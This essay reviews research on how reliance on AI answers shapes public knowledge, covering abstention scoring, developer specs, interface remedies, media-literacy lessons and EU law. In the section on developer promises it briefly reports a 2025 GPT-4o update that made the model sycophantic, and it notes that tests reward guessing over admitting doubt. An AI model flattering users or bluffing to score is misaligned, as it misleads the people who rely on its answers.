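*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an AI system learns from beliefs it has already influenced. In the model, people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. If the system updates quickly, it picks up a large group's errors, repeats them to everyone and then trains on the result. No way of weighting the training data then reliably improves learning across different kinds of society, though some weightings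 do if the system updates slowly. Separate systems for different communities or subjects also help, and replacing them with a single global system makes people less accurate on at least one subject. This is a theoretical reason to worry about relying on a few providers, even if their models are good on average.

### What has happened to the sites that supply the facts

The best measurements come from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release (reported in Kallel and El Louadi, 2026, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*). They compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general decline in online forums is unlikely to explain the drop. Acemoglu and colleagues cite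 a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

Kallel and El Louadi caution that the questions may have moved to private chats. The programmer still gets an answer, but the next person with the same problem can't find it, and only the AI company may be able to learn from the exchange. The count also doesn't show which questions disappeared. Losing the first report of a new bug could do much more harm than losing the thousandth request for help with a common error. People who save time on routine problems may also spend some of it on harder ones and publish what they find.

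For news and health sites, researchers have mainly measured how rarely people click the sources in AI summaries. The later effects, in which publishers lose income, then do less original reporting and leave models with worse material, are still mostly forecasts.

### The case that shared answers help

Most people have never had an adviser who was right 90% of the time on nearly any subject. If many of them now do, false beliefs should become rarer. The earlier experiments with chatbots that debunk conspiracy theories or check headlines give some support for this. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* that AI may reduce variety within each field but make it easier to combine ideas from different fields, though only if people question and rework what the AI gives them.

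Shared answers could also reduce polarisation, but that would not prove that people were better informed. Suppose 70% of one party and 30% of another believe a false rumour, and half of each party asks a model and accepts its verdict. Belief falls to 35% and 15% if the verdict is correct, and rises to 85% and 65% if it is wrong. Either way, the gap between the parties halves from 40 points to 20.

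Some researchers expect beliefs to diverge rather than converge. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) warns that similar models may narrow public debate, but also that agreeable, personalised chats may harden each user's existing views. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* warns that personalised systems may erode people's shared picture of reality. Researchers therefore need to measure whether beliefs are accurate as well as whether they are alike. False belief about claims that models get right should fall in either case, so a fall would not show which is happening. The observations in the table would be more informative.

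| What to observe | If shared answers mainly help | If reliance mainly harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that most models get wrong | Other sources correct the error, and false belief doesn't rise | False belief rises in many groups at once |
| Questions that the evidence leaves open | Views stay varied | Agreement rises without new evidence, or each user's own view hardens |
| Factual disagreements between parties | The gap narrows because the mistaken side moves | The gap narrows because the side that was right moves, or it widens |
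| New subjects | People keep publishing original findings, and answers stay accurate | Original findings become scarcer, and answers get worse |

Researchers could use platform updates to test whether a platform's verdicts change what people believe. They could ask a platform to judge several thousand factual claims before and after it changes its model, and pick out those on which its verdict changed. They would survey the same people about those claims before the update and some months later, including users of that platform, users of others and people who use none. If beliefs changed mainly among the updated platform's users, the platform probably caused the change. The new model will have corrected some verdicts and introduced errors in others, so the survey would also show whether people accept its corrections as readily as its new mistakes.

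## Choosing remedies and checking that they work

Remedies can improve a platform's verdicts or help people decide which verdicts to accept. Developers are best placed to improve the verdicts. Interface designers, schools and users can improve how people judge them, and regulators can push companies towards either kind of remedy. Every remedy has drawbacks. For example, people who become warier of a platform may reject correct answers.

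| Who acts | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Train the model to admit doubt | The model withholds some answers it would have got right | It declines easy questions as often as hard ones |
| Designers | Mark doubtful passages, show sources, ask for the user's own answer first | Time and annoyance | People click past the feature or switch it off |
| Schools and users | Practise checking sources elsewhere, and learn how models fail | Lesson time, and a few minutes for each check | People distrust good and bad answers alike |
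| Regulators | Require risk assessments, data for researchers, and labels | Paperwork, and rules that lag behind products | Companies report their safeguards but not what users end up believing |

### Making "I don't know" worth a model's while

Most tests of language models reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model is right, its expected score for answering is

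p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score under usual marking | Expected score with t = 0.75 | Better choice with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | "I don't know" |
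| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The new marking can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, while another answers 60, gets 55 right and abstains on the other 40. Under the usual marking, the first wins by 70 points to 55. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the second scores 55 − 15 = 40. The second model gives 25 fewer wrong answers, but also 15 fewer right ones.

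The best threshold depends on the stakes. If believing a false answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty should be 10 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 91%. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match penalties to real harm in a general test, because harm varies with the question and the user. They argue that stating the threshold matters more than choosing the perfect one. Stating it allows one model to do best at every level, whereas an unstated threshold gives an advantage to whichever model's caution happens to roughly match the scoring. Some exams for people, including India's JEE entrance exam for engineering colleges, already penalise errors and include this rule in their instructions.

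They also want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on. A separate test of honesty would have little influence if a model lost points on all the others by admitting ignorance. Web search doesn't solve the problem either, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

Kalai and colleagues don't train a model under their rule, but Damani and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2025 by training models with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier score for stated confidence. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy didn't fall. But this kind of training needs questions with known answers, and developers have no such answers for whether an obscure health site is reliable. They would have to hope that caution learned on questions with known answers carries over to judging such sites.

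An auditor can check whether the model follows the instruction without access to its internal workings. They ask the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and count the errors among the answers the model gives. At 90%, no more than about one answer in ten should be wrong. A model that answers the same questions at every threshold isn't responding to the instruction.

### What developers have promised

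Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discusses epistemic autonomy, which is roughly people's ability to reach beliefs through their own reasoning. Anthropic accepts that people can sensibly depend on an AI for information they can't easily verify, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the source is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which "human trust in AIs is suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

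This is close to the idea of appropriate reliance, and it requires more than accuracy. A model could be right nearly all the time while its users trusted it only because it was friendly, in which case they would keep trusting it if it became less accurate.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, two of which apply directly to delegated judgement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The other, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want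 one just because they seem likely to enjoy it.

These values can conflict. If someone asks for a one-word verdict on a health site, giving one does what they asked but helps their own judgement less than explaining who funds the site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

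OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results for 596 short prompts covering 225 points in the version then in force. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and responses that scored at least 6 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

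Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each point is or how often it comes up. There were fewer than three prompts per point, and the prompts were simple everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. An OpenAI model did the grading. The results date from March, so they don't cover the guidance on human agency that OpenAI added in October.

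OpenAI admits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models fall short of the Spec, because training can lag behind it and can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. That seems to have happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic although the Spec prohibited sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of whether 16 models follow their developers' published rules, cites this as an example of a model failing to do so.

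Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, according to *Claude's Constitution*, a set of notes by an outsider. MIT Media Lab has built a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a model respects people's decisions or makes them dependent on it. The lab summarises the results in an "AI Nutrition Label". An independent benchmark like this is useful because it can compare companies that have promised different things.

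However, a test that grades only a model's replies can't show whether users' trust depends on the model's reliability. To find out, a researcher could adapt the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students who got no feedback trusted a bad assistant about as much as a good one. For Anthropic to keep its promise, its model would have to help users tell the difference better, probably by making its weak answers easier to recognise.

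### Changing what the user sees

The easiest change to make to an interface is to add a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard and colleagues find that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in their review. In a trial they cite by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. A warning that appears beside every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

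Signals about a particular answer seem to work better. In a trial included in the review, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Developers who train a model to express doubt therefore also need to find wording that people take seriously.

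Colour can also help people notice likely errors. Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to choose between cars using either ordinary search or a search tool based on a language model. People found the language model more satisfying to use, even though they made worse decisions when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the tool highlighted information that was likely to be wrong, and people spotted substantially more of the errors. Blanchard and colleagues consider such highlighting harder for organisations to implement than a general warning. It also requires a usable estimate of the model's confidence, which not all models have.

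A designer can also show where an answer comes from. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for recording where information originated. With such a record, an interface could group all the pages that copied one report, and the AI Overview about the boxing match would have shown a single source. An interface could also show the best page on each side of a dispute beside the verdict. That design would need its own trial, because some readers might take two links to mean that experts are evenly divided when nearly all of them agree.

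Other designs make people think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these on decisions about nutrition. People had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to ask for it. They relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The three designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, although the second group probably needs more help.

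The ratings create a problem for any company that competes for users, because a feature can work and still do worse in a test of customer satisfaction. Blanchard and colleagues warn that neither satisfaction nor self-reported confidence is a good substitute for measuring appropriate reliance. They suggest recording what people do, such as whether they open a source or revise an answer.

A feature that reduces reliance on wrong answers may not improve people's judgement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people law-school logic problems and estimation tasks. Everyone answered alone first and then saw advice from a language model. Some saw advice with a disclaimer or with uncertain words highlighted, and others saw advice that implied the answer without stating it. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept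 advice that is right.

### Lateral reading and lessons about AI

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about it. The idea comes from Wineburg and McGrew's comparison of 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The historians and students often stayed on a website and judged it by its contents and appearance. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to look up who was behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in much less time.

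Schools can teach the method in little class time. In a later study by Wineburg and colleagues, high-school teachers in one American district gave six 50-minute lessons on it as part of a government course. The 271 students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 similar students who didn't. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so differences between the classes could explain some of the gain.

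Someone who gets a verdict from a chatbot can use the same method. If the chatbot rates a health site as reliable, the user can search for the name of the organisation behind the site and see what medical bodies or newspapers have written about it. The results page may begin with another AI summary, which the user can skip by going to the links below it or using Google's "Web" filter.

Looking elsewhere can backfire when there is little good information to find. Across five experiments, Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check a false news story became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. Lessons in lateral reading should therefore teach students that when a search finds only unknown sites repeating a claim, they should usually conclude that they don't yet know whether it is true.

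Lessons about AI itself are newer, and the evidence for them is thinner. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for middle-school pupils and found that it changed how they used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The paper notes that pupils may know how to question an explanation in other settings but not think to do so when a model's answer is fluent and confident. It recommends lessons that both explain how models work and give pupils practice in questioning their answers. It also recommends assessing pupils by observing what they do instead of relying on what they report.

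That advice fits the study by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people who knew more about AI judged their own performance with it less accurately. A pupil who can explain what a token is may still accept a false answer, and may be more confident about it.

Training can also make people distrust true news as well as false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of online games that teach players to recognise misinformation, using the same distinction between sensitivity and willingness that applies to AI advice. The games made players more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true news from false. The original studies had looked more successful because belief in false items fell.

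Teaching people where models fail, rather than just that they fail, is probably the best protection against this. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. This helped them detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three tasks. A useful lesson on AI platforms might give pupils a mixture of right and wrong answers about obscure people, breaking news, little-known websites and well-documented facts. Pupils would lose marks for rejecting a right answer as well as for accepting a wrong one.

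### What European law requires

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI has four months to comply, which PPC Land takes to mean the end of December and the law firm Slaughter and May takes to mean January 2027. Google Search has had the same status since 2023, so the law should already cover its AI Overviews.

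The main additional duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks, as Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains. The DSA lists four groups of these:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence

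Companies must also pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The list has no separate item for epistemic harm. A false answer about an election would clearly fall under one of the existing items, and bad verdicts on medical websites might too. A gradual decline in people's ability to judge sources is harder to place. A company could leave it out of its assessment without obviously breaking the law, so the Commission would probably have to ask for it. A useful assessment would report how often people ask for verdicts, how often those verdicts are wrong on the subjects people ask about, and how many users open a source.

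Access for researchers may prove to be the most valuable of these duties. Many studies in this field depend on public posts, volunteers' browsing records or figures that companies choose to publish. With data from the platforms, researchers could see whether a user had come across a claim before asking about it, and whether behaviour changed after an update. But approved researchers have to show that their project concerns a systemic risk, so the narrow list could limit them too.

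The EU's AI Act deals mainly with transparency. Under Article 50, companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies with existing systems more time to add the markings.

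Labeling text as AI-generated does little for someone who has deliberately opened a chatbot. Labels are more useful on search pages, since about one in ten American adults told Pew they weren't sure whether they read AI summaries. Even there, readers who see the label still don't know whether to believe the text.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and its voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of them. That category is better suited to a model designed to mislead people than to an honest model that people trust too much.

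Liability could give companies a stronger reason to prevent errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the case concerned the airline's description of its own services, so the ruling may not apply to a platform's opinion of someone else's health site. Courts have also penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. Those rulings leave professionals responsible for checking AI output, which is sensible when clients rely on them but doesn't help ordinary users.

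### Testing a remedy in both directions

A test of a remedy should count both the wrong answers people stop accepting and the right answers they stop reaching. Right answers can be lost in several ways. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to help with quizzes. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer. In another 66, the student followed correct guidance but still gave a wrong answer. A warning would make the first problem worse and would not affect the second.

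Suppose researchers want to test a label that marks doubtful verdicts. They could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit people who already use the platform, and choose questions of the kind they ask it, including some with surprising but true answers.
2. Have everyone answer alone, see the platform's verdict and answer again, without the label.
3. Turn the label on for a randomly chosen half, and repeat the test with new questions of equal difficulty.
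4. For each group, compare how often people reject wrong verdicts and how often they reject right ones, before and after.
5. Record the time people take, and whether they open sources or dismiss the label.
6. Test everyone again after three months, once the label is no longer new.

The group without the label is essential because people's behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the label, such as the company updating its model between the two tests or a scandal about AI in the news.

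Suppose the label raises the rejection of wrong verdicts from 20% to 50%, and of right ones from 5% to 10%. People are now better at telling the two apart, and sensitivity (d′) rises from 0.80 to 1.28. Whether they are better off still depends on how often the platform is wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 verdicts. The label is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict is worse than rejecting a right one by at least the factor in the last column.

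| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Extra wrong verdicts rejected | Extra right verdicts lost | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 6 | 49 | 8.2 |

A remedy like this looks excellent in the many laboratory experiments where about half of the advice is wrong. On a platform that is wrong 2% of the time, the same label would stop people from accepting about eight right verdicts for each wrong one. It could still be worthwhile for questions about medicines, where accepting a wrong verdict may do far more than eight times the harm of rejecting a right one, but not for questions about films.

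The company could therefore show the label only on subjects where mistakes are frequent or dangerous. It would also have to repeat the test when it changed the model, because a label that helped overall when one verdict in ten was wrong may do more harm than good when only one in fifty is wrong.
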